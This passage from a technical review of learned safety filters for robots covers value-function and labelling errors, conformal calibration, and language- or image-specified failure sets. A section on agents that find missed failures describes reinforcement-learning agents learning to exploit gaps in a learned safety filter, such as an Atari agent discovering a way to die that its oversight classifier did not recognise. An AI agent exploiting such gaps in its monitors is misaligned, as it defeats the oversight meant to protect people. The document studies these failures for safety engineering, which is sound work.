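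### The right set with the wrong slope

A barrier filter also depends on the slope of its function, which can be very wrong even when the value is nearly right. Adding a ripple of 0.01 sin(100d) to the correct barrier function for the vehicle, h = d − v²/(2a), moves the edge of the region by at most 1 cm. But the ripple's slope in d varies between −1 and 1, and the slope of h in d is only 1.

At about 15 m from the wall and 10 m/s, the correct function with α(h) = h requires half the available braking. Where the ripple rises most steeply with distance, the filter requires 1.5 times the available braking, so it has no solution. About 3 cm closer to the wall, the ripple slopes the other way and the filter lets the vehicle coast.

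The error in the clearance rule has the opposite effect. The function d − v²/(2a) − 0.5 has the correct slope everywhere, but its edge is half a metre too close to the wall, so an engineer has to test for the two errors separately. If the filter accepts a state that is truly unsafe, the set is wrong. If a run starts in a truly safe state and still fails, the set may be right, and the fault may lie in the slope or the policy derived from it.

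In Jang and Xiao's experiment, the policy was unreliable even though the learned set was almost right. They used DeepReach, which trains a neural network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, for a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. They could not compute exact values, so their reference set contained the states from which at least one of about a thousand control sequences avoided every obstacle for a second. Only 0.7% of the states the network accepted as safe were outside this set. But when the quadrotor used the network's gradient to choose its controls, it crashed from 13% of the accepted states. The gradient may have been poor because the room was almost nine times as large as those the training budget was intended for. The obstacles were specified exactly, so label errors did not contribute to the crashes.

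Wrong labels can also distort the slope. One false alarm among many safe frames forces the classifier's output to drop below zero and rise again over a short distance. The gradient penalty that Nakamura and colleagues use to smooth the margin discourages such dips, including those caused by small real failures. If the slope is limited to 1 and the surrounding safe states have an output of 0.5, the output can't reach zero less than half a unit away from them. A failure region narrower than that either disappears or spreads into the safe states around it.

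### Agents that find the missed failures

Random tests can underestimate how often a reward-seeking agent will run into missed failures, because the agent does not choose at random. Suppose it can choose among 1,000 plans, of which 900 are safe and 100 are dangerous shortcuts, each faster than any safe plan. A classifier rules out 98 of the shortcuts. A random choice among the remaining 902 plans is dangerous about once in 450 times, but an agent that picks the fastest plan takes a missed shortcut every time. If the classifier ruled out one more, the risk from random choices would halve, but that agent would still take the last shortcut.

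Reinforcement learning tends to find plans that pass through failures missing from the unsafe set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if a filter prevents every violation and restricts the agent as little as possible, an agent trained behind it converges to the best policy that meets the safety constraint. The proof applies to whatever failure set the filter protects against. If that set omits a failure on the most rewarding route, the best permitted policy goes through that failure. Zhang and colleagues train the task policy through the filter so that it adapts to the filter's interventions, but a policy trained this way can also learn where the filter fails to intervene.

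The filter's safety policy adds to the problem because it picks the action with the highest estimated value, which favours actions whose safety the network overestimates. Suppose failure is unavoidable from a state because all ten available actions have a true value of −0.2, and the network's errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3. Each action has a one in six chance of getting a positive estimate, but the chance that at least one does is 84%, so the state will usually look safe.

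The clearest evidence that agents exploit a learned filter is still the Road Runner agent of Saunders and colleagues, which found a way to die that the classifier didn't recognise. Even with corrected labels, the agent's death rate was a fiftieth of the rate without oversight, although the aim had been zero. Their Pong classifier had no such gap, probably because the rule in Pong depended only on the paddle's height, so there were few ways to get it wrong.

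Nakamura et al. and Seo et al. gave their latent safety filters a weaker test, using policies that were trained without the filter and so had no chance to learn its gaps. Neither group trained a reward-seeking agent with its filter in place and counted the true failures, so we don't know how large the effect would be.

Seo and colleagues found that the filter's safety policy could increase failures. In one version of their block-pulling task, where the task policy had learned by imitating safe runs, the robot arm failed in 44% of runs without a filter and in 51% with an ordinary latent safety filter. They had found that this filter tends to overestimate the safety of unfamiliar actions and then propose them itself. When the filter also counted unfamiliar transitions as failures, the arm failed in 15% of runs but left the task unfinished in another 28%.

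### Label errors and solver errors

So far, V̂ has been the exact value function for the learned margin, but in most systems a neural network only approximates it. If this solver error is at most ε, the total error is at most e + ε, and a filter that requires the network's value to be at least e + ε is safe. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) proves the solver part of this result, that if the learned values are within ε of the exact ones, a margin of ε ensures that every accepted action is safe. Without that margin, the filter can wrongly accept an action only if its exact value is within ε of zero.

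Engineers can estimate the solver error by simulation. In *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, Lin and Bansal (2022) simulate the network's safety policy from states that the network classifies as safe. They find the highest value the network assigned to any starting state that led to a failure, and use it as the new threshold. They repeat this with new starting states until a round has no failures. In one example, a car had to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m, and they deliberately stopped the network's training early. Four rounds, each with about 76,000 starting states, raised the threshold to 0.37. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies a later version of this correction.

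The correction can't detect wrong labels, because it uses the same margin function to decide whether a run has failed. In the example with the clearance rule, the vehicle that starts 10.7 m from the wall stops 0.7 m away from it, where the learned margin is +0.2, so the simulation counts the run as a success. If nobody has labelled the barrier across the road, a simulated vehicle can drive through it at full speed without affecting the threshold. More simulations and a better network would only bring the result closer to the exact unsafe set for the wrong labels.

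Jang and Xiao's method is designed to make the solver err towards calling safe states unsafe. They prove that the usual training objective is biased towards overestimating safety, because a function that satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation almost everywhere can lie above the true value but not below it. Their network subtracts a non-negative amount from the margin, so its output can exceed the margin only by a slight smoothing error. Training rewards the network for classifying as many states as possible as safe, but penalises it wherever its value would fall even under the best control.

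In nine simulated settings with a car, the network classified no unsafe states as safe, up to the precision of the reference solution, and caused no collisions. It correctly classified between 96.7% and 99.9% of the safe set. Each of the six other methods accepted unsafe states or caused collisions in at least one setting, and their worst collision rates ranged from 0.6% to 15%. Jang and Xiao don't claim a formal guarantee for the trained network. The method receives the position and radius of every obstacle as input, and its safety margin doesn't cover an obstacle missing from that list.

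Correcting the labels doesn't remove the solver error either. Agrawal and colleagues calibrate a threshold for the failure set and apply it to the value function, and they say this assumes the solver's errors are small.

In a small system, an engineer can separate label error from solver error by training the solver on the true margin and comparing the result with the exact unsafe set. In the vehicle experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, the value function trained on the true state and the true margin still accepted 5% of the unsafe states as safe, so wrong labels can't have caused that error.

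For a task like lifting an open bag of sweets, nobody can compute the exact unsafe set, but an engineer can check the classifier's output after the sweets fell out in runs that ended in a spill. If the output was positive, the classifier missed the failure. If it was negative, the failure set correctly included that spill, and the error is in the value function, the world model or the policy.

Zhang and colleagues store unsafe runs and train the value network on them, so an agent that finds a gap in the network also produces the data to close it. But if the classifier misses a failure, more experience doesn't correct the error, because each new visit adds another example marked as safe. Making the solver more pessimistic doesn't solve this either. In Seo and colleagues' original block-pulling test, the arm failed in 33% and 41% of runs under two training methods that lower the values of unfamiliar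 actions, more often than with the ordinary latent safety filter.

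## Calibrating the learned set and what the guarantee then says

Nobody can measure the worst error of a learned failure set, so conformal calibration instead counts how many known hazards the filter lets through. It turns this count into a bound on how often the filter will miss a new hazard, and it works with any classifier or value function. The bound depends on the calibration examples being labeled correctly and on new hazards resembling them.

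### The procedure

As in the maze study, a hazard is an action that leads to failure directly or during the backup manoeuvre. The engineer also needs a score that is higher for more dangerous actions, such as a classifier's output or the safety value with its sign reversed, and must fix it before looking at the calibration data. Mootz and colleagues, who calibrated their maze filters this way, set the threshold as follows:

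1. Collect n hazards that played no part in training and compute their scores.
2. Choose an acceptable miss rate δ and compute k = floor(δ(n + 1)), which means rounding down.
3. Set the threshold τ to the k-th smallest score.
4. In use, refuse every action that scores τ or higher, and run the backup instead.

Suppose there are nine hazards, with scores of 0.31, 0.48, 0.55, 0.60, 0.72, 0.80, 0.86, 0.91 and 0.97, and δ is 20%. Then k = 2 and τ = 0.48. The filter accepts a new hazard only if its score is below 0.48, which would put it among the two lowest of the ten scores. If the new hazard comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so the chance of a miss is two in ten.

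In general the chance is at most k/(n + 1), which is never more than δ. For δ = 2%, k is zero when there are fewer than 49 hazards, and the only way to meet the guarantee is then to refuse everything. Mootz and colleagues had 598 hazards, so δ(n + 1) was 11.98, which rounds down to k = 11. The threshold was therefore the 11th smallest score, and the bound was 11/599, or 1.8%. They took only one hazard from each episode because hazards from the same episode would resemble one another, and counting them separately would overstate the evidence.

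The use of conformal prediction to calibrate safety systems is older than latent safety filters. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used it to tune warning systems for drivers and for robotic grasping, with as few as 1/δ examples. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, the score is the highest spill probability that the world model predicts over a proposed sequence of actions. Agrawal and colleagues calibrate a threshold that sets the size of the failure set itself.

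A low miss rate does not show that a classifier is good. One that gave every action a random score would meet the 2% bound by refusing about 98% of all actions. Even a useful classifier refuses many more safe actions when the threshold is stricter. When Mootz and colleagues tightened δ from 2% to 0.2%, the share of safe actions refused rose from 30% to 67% for the classifier on the unchanged world model, and from 16% to 28% for the one with a separate encoder.

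### What the bound averages over

The 2% is an average over calibration sets as well as over hazards, and an engineer has only one calibration set. Feldman and colleagues note that the true miss rate varies between sets of independent examples, following a Beta distribution. With 49 hazards, about one calibration set in 12 produces a filter that misses more than 5% of new hazards. With 598, only about 3% of sets produce a filter that misses more than 3% of new hazards.

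An engineer who wants 95% confidence that this particular filter misses at most 2% of hazards can use the same distribution to choose a lower threshold. With 598 hazards, the threshold becomes the 7th smallest score instead of the 11th. The minimum number of hazards rises from 49 to 149.

The bound also averages over kinds of hazard, as the maze filters showed. It applies to one hazard at a time, not to a whole deployment. At a true miss rate of 2%, the chance of missing at least one of 100 independent hazards is 87%.

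To get a bound for a whole run, the engineer has to calibrate on runs. Feldman and colleagues calibrated their alarm for stopped flights this way, using one stop state per failed run. The chance that a run fails without an alarm is then at most δ times the policy's failure rate. Suppose at most 1% of runs may fail without an alarm. A policy that fails in 52% of runs needs δ = 1.9% and at least 51 recorded failures, which takes about 98 runs. A policy that fails in 5% of runs can use δ = 20% and needs only four failures, but collecting them still takes about 80 runs, so a better policy saves little labelling.

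For a refusal to prevent failure, the backup must also work. In all 2,500 cases that Mootz and colleagues checked, braking brought the ball in the maze to rest, and it touched nothing afterwards. They prove that if braking would avoid a contact now, it will still do so after a refusal, so the ball can lose this option only when the filter accepts a hazardous action. There is no such proof for a safety policy learned by a network, and a filter with a perfect threshold can still hand control to a policy that crashes.

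### Wrong labels in the calibration set

Suppose labellers mistake a share m of the true hazards for safe actions. These hazards never enter the calibration set. A new hazard has a probability of 1 − m of being one that the labellers would recognise, and the filter accepts such a hazard with a probability of at most δ. Otherwise it is one they would overlook. The calibration set contains no examples of those, so the filter might accept every one. The miss rate can therefore reach

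(1 − m)δ + m

If 5% of hazards are missing, a nominal bound of δ = 2% becomes 0.95 × 2% + 5% = 6.9%. A stricter threshold of δ = 0.2% only lowers this to 5.2%.

This is the worst case. If labellers overlook hazards at random, for example by pressing the wrong key, the remaining hazards are still a fair sample and the bound stays at 2%. But the classifier usually learns from the same people's labels, so it tends to give low scores to the hazards they overlook. If no labeller recognises a certain grip as rough, that grip will be absent from the calibration set and the classifier will rate it as safe. A test on held-out labels would still show a miss rate of 2%, because it would omit the same hazards.

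In conformal prediction generally, label noise may or may not break the coverage guarantee. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) proves that calibration on noisy labels can still cover the true labels, in simplified settings and under some regularity conditions. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) drops the assumptions about how the noise arises and shows that the noise can raise or lower the real coverage relative to the nominal level, depending on the distribution of the scores.

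The opposite error is to label safe actions as hazards. Suppose they make up a share ε of the calibration set. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) points out that the guarantee then covers new examples from the same contaminated mixture, not from the clean part alone. The filter accepts at most a share δ of the mixture. Even if everything it accepts is a true hazard, it misses at most

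δ/(1 − ε)

of the true hazards, a bound that *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) also gives. With ε = 10%, 2% becomes 2.2%. Calibrating at δ(1 − ε) = 1.8% instead restores the 2%, and *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) proves that no higher level would be enough in every case.

False hazards do more harm to the robot's usefulness. Safe actions tend to have low scores, so those mislabeled as hazards pull the threshold down. Suppose a classifier separates safe actions from hazards perfectly, but 60 of the 598 calibration hazards are really safe actions. The 11th smallest score then falls at about the 18th percentile of all safe actions, and the filter refuses everything at or above that score, including about 82% of safe actions. An engineer could delete doubtful hazards from the calibration set, but some of them will be real, and deleting those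 increases m.

### Noisy training labels and clean calibration labels

Calibration takes far fewer labels than training, so an engineer can check them more carefully. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) presents a method for picking safe runs out of a large dataset for a policy to imitate. A network learns from pairs of short clips, each labeled only by which clip is safer, and then scores every run. A separate set of 200 labels, used for calibration, records whether randomly chosen runs went over a safety budget.

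The 200 labels determine how many runs to keep. The procedure starts with the 15% of runs that score as safest and tests whether the labels rule out that more than a quarter of those runs are unsafe. If they do, it tries the safest 20% and continues until a test fails. If the first test fails, it issues no certificate. The probability of certifying a selection that is more than a quarter unsafe is at most 10%.

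Haroon and Fleming then flipped up to 30% of the clip comparisons. With 30% flipped, the share of selected runs that were safe fell by 5 to 14 percentage points in the navigation tasks and by 38 points in a task with a simulated swimmer. The rate of false certificates reached 10% only once and never exceeded it.

This result follows from the design, because Haroon and Fleming kept the 200 calibration labels correct and the statistical test is valid for any score, even a useless one. All their labels came from the benchmark's cost function rather than from people. If human labellers missed 10% of the unsafe runs at random, a selection that looked 25% unsafe would be about 28% unsafe.

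The 10% bound limits how often the procedure issues a wrong certificate across all calibration samples, not the fraction of issued certificates that are wrong. For each trained scorer, Haroon and Fleming repeated the calibration 2,000 times with different samples. In one navigation task, 65% of samples led to a certificate, and 7% of those certificates were wrong. In a harder version of the task, only 5% of samples led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong. Both tasks satisfied the bound because only about 5% of all samples in each led to a wrong certificate.

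The certificate covers the training data, not the policy that learns from it. The runs selected for the swimmer were 14.5% unsafe, well within the limit, but the policies trained on them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20.

### When new hazards differ from the calibration hazards

The ranking argument requires *exchangeability*, which means a new hazard's score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. Independent examples from one source satisfy this, but hazards that an agent runs into while pursuing a goal may not.

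Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random pushes of the ball, but in use a planner chooses the pushes, and they leave a bound for the planner's own proposals to future work. Suppose walls cause 90% of the calibration hazards and a block causes the other 10%, and the filter misses 0.5% of the wall hazards and 15.5% of the block hazards, for an overall miss rate of 2%. If the planner's route leads past the block, so that half of its hazards involve the block, the overall miss rate rises to 8% with the same filter and the same dangers.

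Feldman and colleagues give a bound for such shifts. Let d be the total variation distance between the old and new hazards, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. With n calibration hazards, the miss rate is at most

δ + (2d − d²) · n/(n + 1)

In the block example, d is 0.4, and the bound is about 66% for large n. The true rate is 8%, so the bound can be very loose.

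In their experiment, a simulated quadcopter started on one side of a room or the other, which changed the obstacles it was likely to hit. They used 25 collisions to calibrate the alarm for a 5% miss rate. When a quarter or half of the calibration flights started on one side, the miss rate stayed near 5% whatever the mix of test flights. When none did, misses increased as more test flights started there. An engineer should therefore include every known kind of failure in the calibration set, even if the proportions are only roughly right.

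The filter can also invalidate its own calibration. If it steers the robot away from the places where calibration failures occurred, the remaining failures will happen elsewhere. Feldman and colleagues limit this problem by leaving the original policy unchanged until the alarm sounds. The robot behaves as it did in the calibration runs up to that point, so the bound still applies to the first alarm.

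This isn't possible if the filter changes the robot's behaviour from the start and other agents react. For example, if a car keeps a longer gap because its predictions of other drivers are uncertain, more drivers may cut in, and the old predictions become less accurate. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a safety distance that is still correct for the behaviour it causes. Jahanshahi and Chen similarly repeat their calibration until the radius settles.

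Another remedy is to add an allowance to the threshold each time the policy changes. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) increases the old threshold by β times the largest difference between the old and new policies' actions, where β is the most that the prediction error can grow per unit of difference. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same idea to barrier functions. Suppose the old threshold is 0.5 m, the new policy's speed commands differ by at most 0.1 m/s, and each 1 m/s of difference can add at most 2 m to the error. The new threshold is then 0.7 m. Small updates therefore raise the threshold only slightly, but a filter that replaces full speed with full braking changes the action as much as possible, and the allowance may then be so large that no free space remains.

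### Adjusting the threshold during the run

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) does not assume exchangeability. Its filter, ACoFi, is one of the two that failed in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone. Before each action, ACoFi's value network predicts how safe the action is. After the next image arrives, the filter calculates an updated value from the current margin and the new latent state. It records how much its predictions exceeded the updated values and subtracts an allowance based on this record from the next prediction.

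The filter sets the allowance so that a share δₜ of the recorded overestimates would exceed it, and adjusts δₜ after every step:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + λ(δ − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest overestimate was larger than the allowance and 0 otherwise. With a target of δ = 20% and λ = 0.05, each error lowers δₜ by 0.04, which makes the filter stricter, and each step without an error raises it by 0.01. If δₜ starts at 20%, the share of errors after T steps is within 17/T of the target, so it is at most 37% after 100 steps and at most 21.7% after 1,000. This bound holds for any sequence of observations, even if the filter changes its own data.

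However, an error here is only a disagreement between the value network and its own training target, and the count doesn't use labels of real failures. This is how ACoFi missed the danger in the slippery zone. Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee and state that it doesn't certify the backup policy.

The main safety results for ACoFi also use the learned value as the measure. In a simulated driving task with 1,000 steps per run, the value was below zero for an average of 140 steps with a fixed threshold and 20 with ACoFi at a 10% target. The car reached 0.8 goals per run with ACoFi, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 5.9 without a filter. The network learned from true distances to obstacles, so the experiment didn't test wrong failure labels.

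### Testing the finished system

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) check the value network's predictions against simulation. The simulated task is to overtake one car while avoiding an oncoming one, and a formula defines what counts as a collision or leaving the road. They run the learned safety policy from each of 10,000 states and calculate the value it achieves. They then use the differences between predicted and achieved values to calibrate an allowance for overestimates, which they subtract from the network's prediction before deciding whether to switch to the safety policy.

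A larger allowance did not always make the car safer. Tabbara and colleagues trained five networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The network with the largest allowance, 2.37, failed in 22% of 50 runs, while the one with the smallest, 0.87, failed in 2%. Without a filter, the car failed in 46%. They suggest that a large allowance makes the safety policy take over far from any danger, in situations that were rare in its training. An ensemble that uses whichever network predicts the highest value after its allowance is applied failed in 4% of runs. It was no better than the best single network, but using it did not require knowing which network was best.

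The calibrated switch changes which states the car visits, and Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that this can break exchangeability. They therefore add a second stage that runs the finished system from N new starting states and counts the failures, k. The probability that a future run stays safe then follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. An engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 12% after two failures in 50 runs, or below 0.3% after none in 1,000.

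This second bound applies to whole runs of the system as deployed, including the effects of the filter and its backup policy. It still holds only if future starting states resemble the tested ones, and any change to the policy or the threshold requires new runs.

### Bounding prediction errors along a plan

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan et al., 2026) calibrates the errors of a world model. The planner surrounds its planned path through the latent space with a tube that is meant to contain the real latent states, and a classifier must rate the entire tube as free of violations. For 95% confidence over 20 steps, each step may have a miss rate of at most 5%/20 = 0.25%, which takes at least 399 held-out transitions to calibrate. The chance of a miss in any of the 20 steps is then at most 5%, even if the errors are not independent.

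Their theorem bounds the probability that the real latent states leave the tube. It assumes that errors in use are exchangeable with the calibration errors and that the controller can correct any error within the calibrated limits. Whether the tube contains a violation depends instead on the classifier. They calibrate the classifier on images that break the rule, so its bound applies to a single image from the same source. But the planner searches for states that the classifier accepts, so any violations among those states are ones the classifier has missed.

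In the experiments, the simulator labelled the images by a known rule, such as keeping a gripper below 9 cm. In one task, two simulated arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. The paper's planner avoided the obstacle in all 35 runs and reached the goal in 31, while a latent safety filter based on reachability avoided it in only 13. With no violations in 35 runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as 8% at 95% confidence.

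The table shows what each method bounds and how it decides what is true.

| Method | What the guarantee bounds | Source of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Mootz and colleagues | chance of accepting a new hazard | contacts in a simulator |
| Feldman and colleagues | chance of no alarm in a run that the labeller would stop | a person's stop signals, or a simulator's collisions |
| Haroon and Fleming | chance of certifying a training set with too many unsafe runs | the benchmark's cost function |
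| Huriot and colleagues | long-run share of steps with too large an overestimate | the value network itself |
| Tabbara and colleagues, second stage | chance that a whole run fails | a written failure set |
| Nath and colleagues | chance that latent states leave the planned tube | latent states encoded from camera images |

Only Feldman and colleagues used labels from people. The second stage of Tabbara and colleagues could also use human judges to watch the finished system and record every failure. If the judges saw no failures in 1,000 runs but missed one failed run in five at random, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise only from 0.3% to about 0.4%. If they never recognised some kind of failure, such as a grip that leaves a bruise the next day, the 1,000 runs would put no limit on how often it happens.

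## Changing the failure set while the agent is in use

A failure set that was complete during training can become incomplete while the robot is working. For example, someone might spill coffee, put caution tape around part of a warehouse or roll out a rug that the robot must not dirty. A robot that maps its surroundings by shape treats the coffee and the rug as free floor because both are flat. The people in the room know about the new hazard, but the filter still uses a value function from before it appeared.

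The robot can recompute V whenever a user adds something to the failure set. Alternatively, an engineer can train one network in advance that takes a description of the failure set as an extra input. Both approaches move part of the labelling from the engineer to the user and the software that interprets the user's request.

### From a spoken instruction to a region on the floor

In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) recomputed V for a wheeled robot whose state has only three numbers. The user gives an instruction such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, draws boxes around the matching objects in the camera image. The robot then uses its depth camera to project the boxes onto the floor and adds the region they cover to the failure set.

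To save time, the update starts from the old V instead of the margin function. Most of the map hasn't changed, so most of the old values are still correct. The others are too high, and each sweep of the safety Bellman equation lowers them. Until the sweeps finish, the filter may accept states from which the robot can no longer avoid the new region. In one simulation, the update took three seconds, long enough for the robot to travel 3 m at its top speed. When the instruction came 12 seconds into the run, the robot could not avoid the region completely, and the filter could only steer it out.

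This shortcut can fail when someone removes an obstacle. Suppose the wall in the braking example disappears while the vehicle is 5 m from it at 10 m/s. The old value is −5. Full braking keeps d − v²/(2a) constant, so the best next state also has a value of −5, and every further sweep returns the same value. The vehicle would keep braking for the missing wall, so the computation has to restart from the new margin. Santos and colleagues avoid this problem because their method only adds regions, but a box added by mistake therefore stays in the failure set.

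Labelling errors can now come from the user's wording or from the model's interpretation of it. In a simulated home gym, the robot had to avoid a floor mat and some weights. The region labelled unsafe had 0.83 times the correct area when the instruction named the "floormat and weights", but 4.04 times the correct area, covering most of the room, when it named the "exercise station".

A region can have about the right area and still miss part of the real object. For a rug in a hallway, the area was about right with every wording, but the region overlapped poorly with the real rug because the robot projected only the nearby part of each box. If the projected and real regions have the same area and their overlap is half of the total area they cover, the projected region misses a third of the real one. Santos and colleagues found that the poor overlap had little effect on the robot's route, which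 depended mainly on what the robot detected nearby.

Such errors are fairly easy to find, because the robot can show the user the region on a map. A region that is too large also causes detours and stops, but the safety filter does not intervene when a region is missed. In two simulated scenes and a test with real caution tape, only the robot with both the language input and the safety filter respected every constraint. Each scene had a fixed start and goal, so these tests provide little evidence of how often the method fails. Santos and colleagues leave calibrating the model's output to future work.

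*From Words to Safety* (2025) adds a configuration file that an engineer can read to see how the robot understood the instruction. A language module translates the instruction into this file using predefined templates, which limit what a user can ask for. A perception module locates the objects in three dimensions, and a filter enforces the resulting constraints.

### A picture of the failure

Some failures are easier to show than to describe. In AnySafe, which first appeared in 2025 and was published in 2026, the user provides a picture of the outcome to avoid, such as sweets lying in one corner of a table. Agrawal and colleagues encode the picture as a latent state z_c and compare it with the robot's current latent state z:

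l(z; z_c) = −cos( p(z), p(z_c) )

Here p is a small network called the failure projector, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. A state counts as a failure if l is at or below a threshold δ. With δ = −0.8, for example, the failure set contains every state whose similarity to the picture is at least 0.8.

The value network takes an extra input, z_c, which represents the failure to avoid. During training, random images from the robot's recordings serve as that failure, so the network learns values for many failure sets. It therefore doesn't need retraining when it is given a picture of a new failure. The filter compares the network's value, V, with a threshold δ instead of zero.

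The projector determines which features of the picture matter. For a simulated vehicle, Agrawal and colleagues trained it so that the similarity between two images reflects the distance between the vehicle's positions in them. In tests with 50 different pictures, the filter wrongly accepted 8% of the unsafe states. It accepted 48% without the projector, while a filter trained for one fixed obstacle accepted 4%.

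The filter still needs the information that the projector discards. When the value network received only the projector's output, it lacked the vehicle's heading, and its safety policy avoided failure from only 50% of the safe starting states, down from 92%.

Conformal calibration chooses δ from pairs of images that show the same failure. For the vehicle, two images counted as the same failure if their positions were within 0.5 m of each other, and the target was to miss at most 0.5% of such pairs. This guarantee covers only the failure set, so it is consistent with the filter's 8% error on the unsafe set. According to Agrawal and colleagues, calibrating the value function would require labels for the true unsafe set.

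Calibration controlled the size of the failure set. With thresholds calibrated for radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the vehicle's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m. Although each average exceeded its radius, the safety policy still entered the failure set from 8–12% of the safe starting states.

In a test on a real robot arm, Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 recorded motions that swept objects towards the region in the picture. With the filter, the objects were too close to that region in less than 2% of the recorded states. The filter also detected a new region between two others. Three filters that were each trained for a single region missed it.

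This method can fail if the user chooses an unsuitable picture or the projector compares the wrong features. Suppose a user shows a picture of a crushed sweet because the robot must not crush any. A projector trained on positions would protect only that spot on the table, and the filter would appear to work until the robot crushed a sweet elsewhere. An engineer could find the error earlier by retrieving recorded images whose similarity to the picture is close to the threshold and asking the user which ones show a failure. The method also assumes that the picture resembles something in the world model's training data, and training the projector requires detailed labels, such as the objects' positions in each image.

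### One network for many written constraints

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) train a filter that takes the constraint as text. The encoder of π0.5, a robot policy that follows written instructions, combines two camera images, the constraint text and the arm's position readings into one vector. A value network uses this vector to rate each proposed action. The same movement can therefore get a low value under "avoid the wine bottle" and a high one under "avoid the milk box".

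They tested the filter on simulated arms in 50 scenes per task. In the grabbing and wiping tasks, the sentence named one or two objects to avoid. In the stacking tasks, it named the block to pick up next. The table compares the language filter with separate filters, each trained for one object or block.

| Task and measure | No filter | Separate filters | Language filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grabbing: runs with a collision | 76% | 56% | 46% |
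| Grabbing: runs completed | 100% | 54% | 40% |
| Wiping: runs with a collision | 84% | 58% | 72% |
| Wiping: share of dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks: correct order | 0% | 74% | 80% |
| Stacking four blocks: correct order | 0% | 50% | 64% |

The language filter partly followed the sentence, but it was far from safe. In the grabbing task, it beat the separate filters by five runs, which could be chance. Better perception might not help there, because a version given the exact object positions and a code for the constraint also collided in 46% of runs. In the wiping task, the exact information reduced collisions from 72% to 48%.

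A filter could also reduce collisions by avoiding every object, whatever the sentence said. To test for this, Tabbara and colleagues put two objects in each scene, named one of them in the sentence, and steered the arm towards each in turn. In the grabbing task, the arm hit the named object in 26% of runs and touched the other in 74%. With objects absent from the filter's training, such as a moka pot, these figures were 52% and 60%, so the sentence made little difference. In the wiping task, the figures were 38% and 56% with objects from the training and 56% and 70% with objects absent from it.

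Transfer was better for blocks in new colours. With three blocks, the arm followed the correct order in 82% of runs, about the same as before. With four, the rate fell from 64% to 44%. When cylinders in new colours replaced two of the three blocks, the arm followed the order in 72% of runs, or 64% when the sentence wrongly called the cylinders cubes.

In that last test, the sentence described an object that wasn't there, as a user might by mistake, and the filter usually acted on the colour alone. This may be what the user wanted, but the filter can't report the mismatch. The failure set inside the network is also hard to inspect, unlike a region on a map. An engineer can look for errors by keeping the scene fixed, changing the sentence and checking whether the values change in the right places.

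The filter's training labels came from the simulator's exact distances, which aren't available for failures such as a spill. Tabbara and colleagues therefore tested whether eleven vision-language models could supply labels, using 250 images with a failure and 250 without. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, labelled 95% of the safe images correctly but found only 56% of the failures. Two models found no failures but still had 50% accuracy because half the images were safe. RoboBrain2.0-32B found 86% of the failures but raised false alarms on 64% of the safe images. Newer models may do better, but a filter trained on labels like these would learn their errors for every constraint.

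### Track boundaries and grip

A network can also take measurements of the failure set as input. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) give their network the left and right boundaries of a race track as seen from the car, along with the tyres' grip and the strength of possible disturbances. The boundaries change the failure set, while grip and disturbances change how much larger the unsafe set is than the failure set.

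They trained the network on 27 circuits and tested it in simulation on 11 others. The car never left the track, even when the grip also changed. Compared with filters trained on the test tracks, the filter's intervention rate differed by at most 1.2 percentage points and the car's average speed by at most 0.09 m/s. On a full-size car, a professional driver tried to leave the track but did not succeed in any session.

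These results depend on correct measurements. In simulations with a true grip coefficient of 0.92, the car left the track in 40% of runs when the filter received a value 0.20 too low and in 43% when the value was 0.20 too high. With an error of 0.30 in either direction, it left the track in about 90% of runs. Underestimating the grip therefore didn't make the filter safe, although underestimating the brakes does make it safe in the wall example. Sahin and colleagues suggest that commands chosen for a slippery road can also take a car with more grip off the track.

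A labelling error here would be a wrong boundary, for example from a bad map or a position error. It would show when the car crossed the painted line while the computed margin was still positive. Even with a correct boundary, the wheels on one side can cross the line before the margin reaches zero, because the formula measures the margin from the car's centre of gravity.

Describing a failure set with measurements also lets a system check whether the set is too unusual for the network. Jang and Xiao flag any arrangement of obstacles outside the range used in training. In their most crowded simulated scenes, every unsafe state that the network wrongly accepted belonged to a flagged arrangement. A failure set described by a sentence or a picture has no equally simple range to check.

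### Why separate filters do not combine

When a user adds a second constraint, running a second filter alongside the first and accepting only actions that both accept can fail, as in the earlier example of a vehicle caught between a wall and a lorry. In general, the value for both failure sets together is at most the smaller of the two separate values.

To prove this, let l₁ and l₂ be the two margins and V₁ and V₂ their value functions. The margin for both sets together is l = min{l₁, l₂}, with value function V. Since l is never greater than l₁ or l₂, monotonicity ensures that V is never greater than V₁ or V₂:

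V(s) ≤ min{ V₁(s), V₂(s) }

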